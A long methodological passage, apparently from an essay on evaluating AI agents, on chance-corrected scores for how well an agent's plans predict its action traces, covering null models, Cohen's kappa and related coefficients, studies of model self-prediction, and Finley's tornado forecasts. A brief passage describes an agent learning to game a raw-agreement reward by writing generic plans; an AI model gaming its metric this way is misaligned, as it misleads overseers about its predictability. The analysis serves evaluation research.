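Small samples cause a further problem, because a step that never occurred in the other traces has a base rate of 0, and a match on it would be worth infinitely many bits. The D that opens trace 3 is an example. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number λ to every count:

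q = (n_j(a) + λ) / (n_j + kλ)

where k is the number of action types. With λ = 1, three other traces and five types, the D has a base rate of 1/8 and is worth 3 bits. With λ = 0.1 it is worth 5.1 bits. When there are so few traces, the grader's choice of λ largely decides what a rare match is worth.

Even so, the weights separate plans with equal raw agreement. Plans 2 and 4 each matched three of four steps, but with λ = 1 and before any penalty for misses, plan 2's matches score 6.4 bits and plan 4's score 3.8. Plan 2 correctly predicted a test in third position, where every other trace has an edit.

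A grader can reasonably weight predictions by time or risk instead of information. In the runs that Chen and colleagues examined, 17% of tool calls took up 97% of the total tool time, so a predictor that got only those calls right would have a hit rate of 17% but could save nearly all the time spent waiting for tools. A supervisor might give extra weight to predictions about deleting files or sending messages, however common or rare those actions are.

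The base rate must also use the same matching rule as the score. For a step that makes up 5% of actions, a match scores 4.3 bits if the plan has to name its exact position. If the step can occur anywhere in a trace of 20 independent actions, the chance of a match rises to 64% and a match scores only 0.64 bits.

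## Plans written by another model for the same task

A plan can score higher than shuffled plans, templates and frequency predictors without containing anything particular to the agent that wrote it. In the repair example, plan 3 beat all of these because it put documentation first. But if the request for task 3 mentioned that a library had changed and linked to its new manual, almost any competent reader would expect the agent to open the manual first. The plan would then show that its author understood the request, but not that the author knew how this agent works.

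To test whether a prediction reflects knowledge of the agent, the grader needs a null based on an equally good understanding of the task. The natural choice is a plan another model wrote for the same task, graded against the same trace. The table adds such plans to the example, with steps matched by position.

| Task | Trace | Agent's plan | Matches | Other model's plan | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
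| 1 | S R E T | S R E T | 4 | S R E T | 4 |
| 2 | S E T T | S E T D | 3 | S R E T | 2 |
| 3 | D S E T | D S E T | 4 | D S E T | 4 |
| 4 | S E E T | S R E T | 3 | S R E T | 3 |
| Total | | | 14 of 16 | | 13 of 16 |

The chance level is 13/16, or 0.81, which gives a corrected score of 0.33. The corrected score was 0.76 against shuffled plans and 0.60 against the template. The documentation step in task 3 no longer adds to the corrected score, because the other model predicted it too. If the rule requires only the same order, both sets of plans match 14 steps and the corrected score is 0.

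A permutation test for this null swaps authors instead of tasks. If authorship doesn't matter, either plan for a task was equally likely to be the better one. The grader therefore flips a coin for each task, exchanges the two scores on heads, and recomputes the difference in totals. In this example, the two authors' scores differ on only one task, by one match, so half of all coin flips give a difference at least as large.

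### What to hold equal

The other model should get everything the agent had when it wrote its plan: the request, the standing instructions, the list of tools and the contents of any file the agent had already opened. If the other model saw only the request, its plan would score worse than one the agent wrote after looking at some code, because the other model had less information. As with any null, the two plans also need the same number of steps and level of detail.

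Even with equal information, one model may simply be better at planning. Suppose model A's plans match A's traces 80% of the time and model B's plans match them 70% of the time. This looks like self-knowledge until the grader tries both sets of plans on B's traces and finds 78% for A's plans and 68% for B's. A is the better planner for either agent. If a(X, Y) is the share of predictions in X's plans that Y's traces fulfil, then

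own-author advantage = ½ × [a(A, A) − a(B, A) + a(B, B) − a(A, B)]

The formula cancels constant differences in how well the two agents plan and in how predictable they are. Here it gives (80 − 70 + 68 − 78)/2 = 0.

The agent's own plan may also match the trace better than another model's plan because it influenced what the agent did. To remove this effect, the grader can ask for the plan in one session and run the task in another, where the agent can't see the plan. Grading against a run where the agent can see its plan is still useful to a supervisor who wants to know which plan better predicts the agent's actions, but it can't show whether the agent predicted its own behavior or just followed the plan.

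### Asking about AI agents in general

In a version of this null that takes less work, the grader gives the same model the same information but asks it what "a capable AI agent" would do, instead of what it would do itself. Blandfort and Pawar used both versions in their forecasting study and varied how much information the models received. Their twelve entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus three frontier models that each ran with and without reasoning.

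| What the model or models received | Whose behaviour they predicted | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | their own | 0.04 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | their own | 0.19 |
| The exact test items | their own | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items (average of the other models' answers) | their own | 0.35 |

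More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between the self-question and the generic question was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from the self-question is probably small.

Averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors, which can raise the 0.35. When Blandfort and Pawar scored models' answers one at a time, they correlated at 0.27 with the answerer's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. So a consensus of ten rival plans is a harder null to beat than one rival plan, and a grader who wants to test authorship alone can compare single plans.

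The null's wording also affects its score. In a separate check on the six smaller models, the researchers rewrote in the third person everything before the final question, keeping the same facts in the same order and the length within 15% of the original. Given the exact items, the models then scored 0.37 when asked about themselves and 0.38 when asked about a generic assistant. But when the models had only a description, the rewriting cut the generic question's score from 0.19 to 0.06, so a null can look weak merely because its prompt is worse.

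The generic null, a plan written for "a capable AI agent", can also be too strong. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict a named rival's results on exam questions, the predictions fitted the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the rival's (0.21). Apparently a model starts to solve a question as it reads it, and its own difficulties affect its prediction. A model writing a generic plan may likewise describe how it would do the task itself. The generic null would then contain some of the self-knowledge it is supposed to exclude, which is a reason to prefer another model's plan where one is available.

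These are forecasts of rates, so a model could do well on them without knowing which file it will open next. On the four agentic evaluations, the models saw only the opening state, so poor forecasts may reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction. Two of the four measured how often an agent in simulated airline customer service broke policy and how often it passed the customer to a human. On these two, the self-question did better than the generic one (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02), though the other models' average did about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21). Each correlation rests on only seven situations per model, so I would not rely much on either comparison.

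The strongest predictor in the study was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.53 and didn't require asking any model for a prediction. After the researchers controlled for this average, predictions from the exact items still added a little (a partial correlation of 0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20), which could reflect self-knowledge or just careful reading of the items. The equivalent for plans is to grade another agent's trace on the same task as if it were a plan. This is a severe test because a trace includes reactions to surprises that no planner could have foreseen.

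### Explanations as predictions

A more favourable result comes from research on explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model answered one question of a pair, for instance whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A predictor, which was another language model, then guessed how the first model would answer the other question, about a slightly different patient. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers averaged over five predictors and reported

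normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

This measure uses the same formula as the corrected score. Accuracy with the explanation replaces raw agreement, and accuracy without it replaces chance agreement. For Qwen3-32B, the explanation raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, so the gain was 0.102/0.288, or about 0.36. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

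The null in this formula includes the original question and answer but not the explanation. A positive gain therefore shows that the explanation helped the predictor, though perhaps any sensible text would have. Without an explanation, predictors predicted a change too often. In cases where the model's answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b predicted a different answer 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it.

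Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The last column below shows their figures converted into a corrected score, with accuracy under the other model's explanation as the chance level. The score is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the gain from a model's own explanation and c is the gain from the other model's. The accuracy without any explanation cancels out.

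| Model family | Gain, own explanation | Gain, other model's explanation | Corrected score against the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 0.06 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 0.04 |

A model's own explanation had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points over another model's, and the 95% interval excluded zero in every family. The advantage held even when the other model was stronger. But the other model's explanation still provided about nine tenths of the gain, and changing the null lowers the score from about a third to about a twentieth.

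The choice of null can also change how the models rank. In a further test on the Qwen 3 family, the baseline withheld both the model's original answer and the explanation from the predictors. Qwen3-0.6B, which had the smallest gain under the usual baseline, now had the largest. It gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so a predictor that had seen one answer could predict most of the others.

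When a plan is graded by how well a reader can forecast from it, the score also depends on the reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers to yes/no questions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 0.31 for a weaker model and 0.15 for a stronger one, which already predicted well without help. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement only partly corrects for this difference. In Mayne and colleagues' data, explanations raised one predictor from 65.0% to 76.9% and another from 79.4% to 84.2%, which gives corrected scores of 0.34 and 0.23 for much the same kind of text. Grading plans with a fixed matching program avoids this problem.

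### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, most of the information a model gave about itself could have come from another model. They differ on the small remainder, which Mayne and colleagues detected and Blandfort and Pawar could not.

A difference in precision may explain some of this. The forecasting study calculated each correlation from between 7 and 33 situations, while the explanation study had thousands of question pairs and five predictors. The forecasting study could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one in the table.

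An explanation also concerns one decision that the model has just made, and the predictor applies it to a nearly identical case. For Qwen3-32B, the gain shrank as the cases became less similar. A rate across many situations is harder to report because the model doesn't compute it while producing any single answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is one reason training can teach a model to predict a single response without teaching it its general habits.

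Something like embarrassment may also have biased the forecasts, many of which concerned discreditable behaviour such as lying under pressure. On harmful behaviours, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower on average than those they predicted for a generic agent. In a test of misuse under pressure, every model predicted that it would never do it, so the predictions could not track any variation in behaviour. Most of the questions about patients and incomes gave less reason for such a bias. On moral dilemmas, the advantage of a model's own explanation fell to 0.9 points.

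A plan resembles an explanation in that it concerns one specific task and usually contains nothing embarrassing. It resembles a forecast in that it comes before the behaviour. I guess that an agent's own plan predicts its trace slightly better than another model's plan does, with the largest advantage in the first few steps, but neither study graded plans. Agents also tend to read their own plans, which could easily produce a larger advantage because the agent is following the plan rather than because it predicted its own behaviour well.

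### When training moves the chance level

Developers can train a model so that its words and actions agree, and this can change the null as well as the score. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-CTRL* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model stated a rule for a category of requests, such as those involving personal data, and separately responded to requests in that category. A panel of language-model judges scored whether the responses followed the rule. One version of the training changed only the rules, another only the responses, and a third both.

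A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then predicted whether the trained model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Accuracy without the rule | Normalized gain from the rule | Implied accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | −0.09 | 71% |
| Rules changed to fit responses | 73.2% | 0.81 | 95% |
| Responses changed to fit rules | 78.5% | −0.29 | 72% |

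Changing the rules had the hoped-for effect, and changing both the rules and the responses gave a gain of 0.66. Changing the responses seems to have lowered the gain, but accuracy with the rule hardly changed, while the chance level rose. Had the chance level stayed at 73.0%, the gain would have been about −0.03, slightly better than before training.

Pres and colleagues explain that the original rules were vague, so training the model to satisfy them pushed it towards a generic, well-behaved default that an outsider would expect anyway. The change was still useful, as it cut the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. A control model, trained on a judge's general approval with no stated rule, became even more predictable, at 81.5%.

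Blandfort and Pawar saw a similar shift when they trained models on records of their own behaviour. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.218. But the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, which used no information from Llama, also rose, by 0.126. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore coincided with Llama behaving more like the other models.

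Training an agent to follow its plans could make its behavior more regular in the same way. Other models' plans and template plans would then match its traces better, and the corrected score might fall even though the agent's own plans were just as accurate. After such training, the grader has to score the null plans again on new traces, and anyone comparing the agent before and after needs the raw agreement and the chance level as well as the corrected score.

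An agent rewarded for raw agreement alone could also learn to plan only the steps it always takes. Pres and colleagues report that their models similarly tended to collapse towards rules like "be safe" for every situation, and that preventing this took structured prompts and extra rewards. Rewarding an agent for how much better its plan matches the trace than another model's plan does would remove the incentive to write such generic plans.

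### Predictors that ignore the plan

A language model that reads the plan and forecasts the agent's actions may work from the task description and barely use the plan. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this with simpler systems, classifiers that sort texts into classes such as news topics or professions. Four language models tried to predict the label a classifier had given each text, with or without examples of its decisions and explanations of how it worked.

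The researchers chose the test texts so that the classifier had mislabelled half of them. A simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. On several of the six datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the text and the class names. A simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 0.7, which means that another model would make many of the same mistakes on its own.

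The explanations added little to this. The most useful kind listed the concepts the classifier relied on, and it generally improved scores by one to three points for three of the four simulators. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered the score. Any two types of prompt led to the same label 77% to 90% of the time. On film reviews, the simulators' labels matched the classifier's only 45% to 53% of the time. When the simulators were given only the class names, more than 90% of their labels matched the true sentiment, so they were evidently judging the reviews themselves rather than predicting the classifier's labels. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier, even where the simulator disagreed, generally lowered its score.

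Poché and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have contained little of use. Their simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did no reasoning. The result also doesn't account for the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured. A predictor that ignored explanations would do equally well whoever wrote them, so ignoring them would hide a difference between writers rather than create one.

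Hiding the class names, which should force a simulator to rely on what it is given, caused a different problem. The researchers added a dummy explanation that only revealed which real class each anonymous label stood for. Although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked, it beat the best real method by 0.022 and no explanation by 0.138. The equivalent for plans is a "plan" that restates the request. If a predictor forecasts as well from this restatement as from the agent's plan, the agent's plan has contributed only the task description.

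Poché and colleagues recommend testing more heavily on the classifier's errors, where imitating the classifier differs most from doing the task well. The equivalent for plans is to test more heavily on steps where the agent did something that other models' plans did not predict. The grader should use one group of models to find those steps and a different group to write the null plans. If the same plans serve both purposes, the null will fail on every selected step because the steps were chosen that way, and a lucky guess in the agent's plan will look like self-knowledge.

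## Kappa and other chance-corrected coefficients

Most of the null models described so far need extra material, such as a template or another model's plans. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from the graded plans and traces alone. The plan replaces one human observer and the trace replaces the other.

The calculation starts with a table of predicted against actual steps. This one covers the repair agent's four tasks, with steps matched by position.

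| Planned step | Agent did S | R | E | T | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The 14 matches lie on the diagonal. Kappa's chance level is the agreement to expect if the totals stayed the same but the planned steps had no connection with the actual ones. The plans name S in 4 of 16 places and the agent searches in 4 of 16, so a random planned step and a random action are both S with probability 4/16 × 4/16. Adding up all five types gives

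chance level = (4×4 + 2×1 + 4×5 + 4×5 + 2×1) / 16² = 60/256 = 0.234

kappa = (0.875 − 0.234) / (1 − 0.234) = 0.84

That is almost exactly the score against random letters, because this null is nearly as weak. It amounts to pooling the plans' individual steps and drawing one at random for each action, so it reflects how common tests are, but not that they usually come last.

### How the coefficients differ

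Several other coefficients and the normalized simulatability gain for explanations use the same formula and differ only in the chance level. In the table, p(a) is the share of planned steps of type a, t(a) is the share of actions of that type, m(a) is the average of the two, and k is the number of types.

| Coefficient | Chance level | In the example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holley and Guilford's G | 1/k | 0.200 | 0.844 |
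| Cohen's kappa | sum of p(a) × t(a) | 0.234 | 0.837 |
| Scott's pi | sum of m(a)² | 0.238 | 0.836 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as pi, adjusted for sample size | 0.214 | 0.841 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (1 − sum of m(a)²) / (k − 1) | 0.190 | 0.846 |

Pi merges the two sets of frequencies, which makes sense if the two sides are interchangeable, like two annotators with the same instructions. A plan and a trace are not, so kappa's separate totals suit them better. Pi's chance level exceeds kappa's by a quarter of the sum of (p(a) − t(a))², which is usually small and is 1/256 in the example.

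Alpha has the same chance model as pi, but draws its two random labels without replacement from all 32 in the table, which matters only in small samples. Krippendorff also defined it by disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

If all misses count equally, this is the usual formula rearranged. This form is useful because some misses can count less than others. For example, if the agent ran the whole test suite, a grader might give a small penalty to a plan that predicted one test and a full penalty to a plan that predicted a search instead.

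Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived AC1 from a different idea of chance, in which raters guess only some of the time and agree by chance only when at least one is guessing. The guesses can't be observed, so AC1 estimates their rate from the labels. The raters might be guessing every time if the labels are equally common, but they probably aren't if one label dominates. For two labels, a guess produces agreement half the time and the estimated rate of guessing is 4m(1 − m), where m is the average share of one label, so the chance level is 2m(1 − m).

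A dominant label therefore lowers the chance level under AC1, whereas it raises it under kappa and pi. Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* describes two coders who each use one of two labels 95% of the time. If they label at random, they still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), which is the chance level under both kappa and pi. Under AC1 the chance level is 9.5%. In the repair example no action dominates, so the five scores differ by only 0.01.

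### Kappa by position

The pooled table leaves out the order of the steps, which is part of what a plan predicts. A grader can account for the order by calculating the chance level separately at each position.

| Position | Planned steps | Actual steps | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 S, 1 D | 3 S, 1 D | 10/16 |
| 2 | 2 R, 1 E, 1 S | 1 R, 2 E, 1 S | 5/16 |
| 3 | 3 E, 1 T | 3 E, 1 T | 10/16 |
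| 4 | 3 T, 1 D | 4 T | 12/16 |

The average is 37/64, or 0.578. The corrected score is (56/64 − 37/64) / (1 − 37/64), which is 19/27, or 0.70. Switching between pooled coefficients changed the score by at most 0.01, while accounting for position lowered kappa by 0.13.

The position-wise chance level is also the average agreement over all 16 pairings of a plan with a trace. At position 1, three plans and three traces have S, so 3 × 3 = 9 pairings match on S and one matches on D, which gives 10/16. The other positions work the same way. Over the four positions, the plans match their own traces 14 times and other traces 23 times, for a total of 37 matches out of 64 comparisons.

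Leaving out the own pairs gives 23/48, or 0.479, the chance level for shuffled plans. Position-wise kappa and shuffling are therefore the same null model, except that kappa includes each plan's own trace and so gives the null some of the information under test. If s is the corrected score against shuffled plans and n is the number of tasks, then

position-wise kappa = (n − 1)s / (n − s)

With s = 0.76 and n = 4, this gives 0.70. With 500 tasks, the two scores differ by less than 0.001.

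Shuffling can extend kappa to matching rules that don't produce a table of predicted against actual steps. If a predicted step may match anywhere in the trace, it isn't paired with a single action, so the grader can't fill in the table. The grader can still estimate chance agreement by averaging over shuffled pairings.

### Plans and traces of unequal length

If a trace is shorter than the plan, the grader can fill the remaining positions with an extra label, "ended", that no plan predicts. The link with shuffling still holds if every planned step has equal weight.

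One extra action causes a bigger problem because it shifts everything after it, as when the plan is S R E T and the trace is S S R E T. Researchers who study behaviour have the same problem when two observers record a sequence of events without times, because one missed event misaligns the two records. Alignment kappa first lines up the records with an algorithm that biologists use on DNA. The algorithm can insert gaps, each with a penalty, and finds the alignment with the lowest total penalty. Here it would put one gap after the S in the plan, so that all four planned steps match. The researcher then calculates kappa from the aligned pairs.

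Alignment kappa's developers tested it on simulated observers of known accuracy. When the observers were at least 90% accurate, kappa was 0.60 or higher under most reasonable conditions. Sequence length, the number of codes and differences in how common the codes were had little effect. Kappa fell when observers could miss events or record events that hadn't happened. The developers recommend alignment costs that favor pairing two different codes over inserting gaps.

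These results look reasonable for accurate observers. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, and who choose between two equally common codes, would agree 82% of the time without any alignment, for a kappa of 0.64. But they agree that often because they are describing the same events. Alignment raises agreement even between unrelated sequences, because the algorithm searches for the best pairing and kappa's formula doesn't correct for that search.

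If two long random sequences use four equally common action types, the best alignment with unpenalized gaps matches about 65% of the steps. The label frequencies imply a chance level of 25%, so the corrected score would be about 0.53, even though the sequences are unrelated. Treating a gap as a fifth label lowers the score only to about 0.35. Penalizing gaps should reduce the inflation, since it gives the algorithm less freedom to line up matching steps.

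The repair example shows the same effect. Alignment changes nothing for the four real pairs, so pooled kappa stays at 0.84. But once the grader aligns borrowed plans too, the score against them is only 0.45, as under the same-order rule. Giving the null plans the same alignment as the real ones fixes the problem.

Alignment also works badly when the trace is much longer than the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's median session had six planned steps and 59 actions. Even if all six steps appeared in order, the other 53 actions would be aligned with gaps, and agreement over the whole alignment would be 10%. A plan is usually a summary, so a grader has little reason to count every unplanned action as a disagreement.

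### Simulating chance instead of calculating it

Researchers who annotate texts have developed estimates of chance agreement that account for how items are aligned. In many annotation tasks, people choose where each relevant passage begins and ends and then label it, so two annotators can mark different numbers of passages, just as a plan and a trace can have different numbers of steps.

Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, propose a coefficient for such tasks. Gamma pairs the passages so as to minimise the total "disorder", which is the sum of penalties for differences in position, differences in label and passages without a partner. Then

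gamma = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

To find the expected disorder, a program generates random annotations and searches for their best alignment too, so the search lowers both the observed and the expected disorder. The program needs few random samples; in one worked example, 16 were enough to estimate the average disorder to within 2% with 95% confidence.

To make random annotations from a single text, the program cuts an annotator's sequence at a random point and swaps the two parts. With several texts, it compares one annotator's marks on one text with another annotator's marks on a different text. Shuffling plans uses the same idea.

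Mathet and colleagues recommend estimating the chance level from the whole collection where possible. Suppose positive, negative and neutral labels are equally common across a collection, so the chance level is 0.33. If one text has only positive and neutral passages, half of each, the chance level estimated from that text alone would be 0.5. But the annotators avoided the negative label because of the text's content, not by chance. Similarly, an agent may read no documentation on one task because the task didn't require it, so the chance level for plans should be estimated from many tasks.

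Cutting and swapping also works poorly for plans, because plans have a natural beginning and end. Cutting S R E T in the middle and swapping the halves gives E T S R, in which the agent edits and tests before it searches. In the repair example, plans altered this way match only 2 of 48 steps, so the chance level is 0.04 and the corrected score is 0.87, which is higher than the score against random letters.

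Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation*, criticise such shifts because the result depends on where the passages lie. They also object to mixing data from all texts, since this hides differences in chance agreement between tasks. Their null model keeps the number and lengths of each annotator's passages fixed and treats every arrangement without overlaps as equally likely.

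In one of their examples, two annotators mark the places in "I visited the NIH campus in MD". The first marks "the NIH campus" and "MD" separately, and the second marks "the NIH campus in MD" as one place. The first has marked four words and the second five, and they share four, so F1, the usual overlap measure, is 2 × 4 / (4 + 5), or 0.89. If both placed their passages at random, they would share 3.1 words on average, which gives a chance level of 0.69 and a corrected score of 0.64.

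For plans, the nearest equivalent is to shuffle each plan's steps. In the repair example, this gives a chance level of 0.25 and a corrected score of 0.83. Equal probabilities may be reasonable for place names, which can appear almost anywhere in a sentence, but tests mostly come late in a repair, so this null gives a plan credit for following the usual routine.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists argued about chance agreement long before Cohen published kappa in 1960. In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported on three months of experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) combines the results into one table.

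| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected Finley's percentage for chance. The calculation is the same as for kappa:

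chance level = (100 × 51 + 2,703 × 2,752) / 2,803² = 0.947

corrected score = (0.966 − 0.947) / (1 − 0.947) = 0.355

(The last figure uses unrounded values.) Meteorologists now call this the Heidke skill score, after a 1926 paper. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, describes the result as a 36% improvement over random chance.

Gilbert's constant forecast is a template, and it is a much stronger null. Against it, Finley's corrected score is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. Kappa instead compares Finley's forecasts with 100 tornado warnings issued at random. Finley did better than that because his forecasts contained information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. But warnings raise the number of correct forecasts only if more than half of them are right, so Finley would have been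 right more often if he had never issued one.

Catching dangerous events may matter more than the number of correct forecasts. According to Murphy, Nichols argued in 1890 that a tornado warning is justified at a lower probability than an ordinary forecast because the danger is greater. Someone supervising an agent might similarly want to be warned about every plan that could lead to deleted files, even if most of the warnings turned out to be false.

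Other corrections gave different scores for the same table. Gilbert left out the correct forecasts of no tornado and got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the share of quiet periods with a false alarm (2.6%) from the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (54.9%) and got 0.523. Doolittle criticized his own correction. He objected to averaging success over predictions as different as "tornado" and "no tornado", and wrote that removing chance from the mixture "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". His objection is a good reason to publish the whole table of predicted against actual steps along with any coefficient. In the repair example, the table shows that the plans were right about reproduction only half the time and about searches every time.

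### High agreement and low kappa

The best-known objection to kappa is that it can be close to 0 when two observers agree almost all the time. In an example from Gwet, two raters both label 118 of 125 people positive and disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of cases, but kappa is −0.02 and pi is −0.03. AC1 is 0.94, which Gwet considers far more consistent with the data. Xie (2013) recounts that Feinstein and Cicchetti made this paradox well known in 1990, after others had raised problems with kappa for over a decade.

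Krippendorff replies that disagreements about rare categories are more serious, and Mathet and colleagues agree. Suppose five of 5,000 patients have a rare disease. If one doctor diagnoses all five and another diagnoses none, they agree on 99.9% of patients and kappa is 0. Their agreement about the healthy patients is no reason to trust their diagnoses of the disease.

This reply is convincing for plans. At the final position in the repair example, where every trace has a test, kappa is 0, pi is −0.14 and AC1 is 0.74. Kappa is the most useful of the three here, because the plans predicted their own traces no better than they predicted the traces of other plans.

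AC1 is 0.96 for Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.98 for never forecasting a tornado, so a forecast with no information scores higher than one with some. Kappa, by contrast, is 0.36 for Finley's forecasts and 0 for never forecasting a tornado.

Gwet's simulation provides serious evidence for AC1 when raters sometimes guess. The simulated raters guessed 5% of the time and were otherwise correct, with 95% of cases positive. Kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 39%, while AC1 was off by less than 1%. But true reliability here depends on how often the raters agree without guessing, which is a different question from whether a prediction contains information about the task. An agent that ends every plan with a test isn't guessing and may be certain and correct, even though that prediction contains nothing about the task.

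Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, compared ten coefficients on all 1,028,789 two-by-two tables with up to 68 cases. They concluded that G was the best measure of agreement, closely followed by AC1. For a fixed number of labels, however, G is only raw agreement on a different scale. It would rank any two sets of plans in the same order as raw agreement, so it can't correct for habits.

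### Dependence on how common the steps are

Suppose an agent's plans are right 90% of the time about whether it will read documentation, both on tasks where it does and on tasks where it doesn't. Raw agreement is then 90% in every case, but kappa is 0.80 if the agent reads documentation on half of its tasks, 0.43 if it does so on 5%, and 0.14 on 1%. Critics see this as a flaw, since the plans are equally accurate in all three cases.

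The drop reflects a real weakness, because false alarms outnumber correct predictions when a step is rare. If the documentation step occurs 5% of the time, only 32% of the plans that mention it would be right, and at 1% only 8%. But the critics are right about comparisons, because a lower kappa on a new set of tasks may reflect only a difference in how evenly the steps are spread. A grader should therefore also compare raw agreement and the hit rate for each step.

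Kappa can also be higher for plans that predict the frequencies of step types less accurately. Suppose plans contain 60 edits and 40 tests, and 60 of the 100 steps match the trace. Kappa is 0.13 if the agent made 70 edits, but 0.26 if it made only 30, half as many as planned.

This is because 60 matches are harder to get in the second case, where no arrangement of the planned steps could match more than 70 of the actions, compared with 90 in the first. Predicting too many edits already lowers raw agreement, and kappa measures how well the plans placed the edits. Wrong frequencies lower pi more than kappa, giving scores of 0.12 and 0.19, but the order stays the same.

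The choice of unit has a similar effect, so scores are comparable only if the graders used comparable units. Suppose a plan names 15 files and the agent opens 15, 10 of which the plan named. If the grader checks every file in the project, agreement in a project with 50 files is 0.80 and kappa is 0.52. With 500 files, agreement is 0.98 and kappa is 0.66, because there are 450 more files that the plan didn't name and the agent didn't open. Carletta warns of the same problem in marking where one part of a conversation ends and the next begins, since a researcher could count a possible boundary after every clause, word or speech sound.

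### When every plan and trace is the same

If every plan and every trace is S R E T, raw agreement and the position-wise chance level are both 1, so position-wise kappa is undefined. The score against shuffled plans is also undefined. An agent that predicted every step correctly therefore gets no score on either measure, which may seem unfair.

But when all the plans and traces are identical, they can't show whether the agent planned for each task. An agent that understood each task and saw that it needed the usual four steps would produce the same plans as one that never read the tasks. No coefficient can distinguish the two, so the score should be left undefined, with raw agreement and the chance level both reported as 1.

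Some methods still give a score. Pooled kappa is 1 on these data because its chance level is only 0.25 when four types are equally common. AC1 is 1 at every position. In the simulations, Gwet replaced a chance level of 1 with 0.99999 for kappa and pi, which also gives 1 when agreement is perfect. A grader who used any of these methods would give a perfect score to an agent that always writes the same plan.

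Nearly identical data cause almost as much trouble. Suppose 499 of 500 traces end in a test and the other ends in documentation. Kappa for the final step is 1 if the plans predict all 500 endings correctly and 0 if they predict a test every time, so the entire score depends on one task. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help only slowly, so it is better to add tasks that require different steps.

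### Verbal grades

Many researchers describe a kappa with a word such as "substantial". Silveira and Siqueira set out three common scales, which disagree with one another.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | fair | fair | poor |
| 0.70 | substantial | good | intermediate to good |
| 0.76 | substantial | good | excellent |
| 0.84 | almost perfect | very good | excellent |

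Grading agreement scores with terms like "good" has some use when everyone calculates chance in the same way and wants the labels for similar purposes. Carletta reports that content analysts, who sort texts into categories, generally regard a score above 0.8 as good reliability and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff described these thresholds but added that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the researcher intends to use the data.

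Neither condition holds for plans. On Landis and Koch's scale, the repair agent's plans are "almost perfect" by pooled kappa (0.84), "substantial" by position-wise kappa (0.70), and "fair" against another model's plans (0.33). A grader should therefore report the null model and matching rule with the score, and omit the scale's label.

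## Grader errors, run-to-run variation and uncertainty

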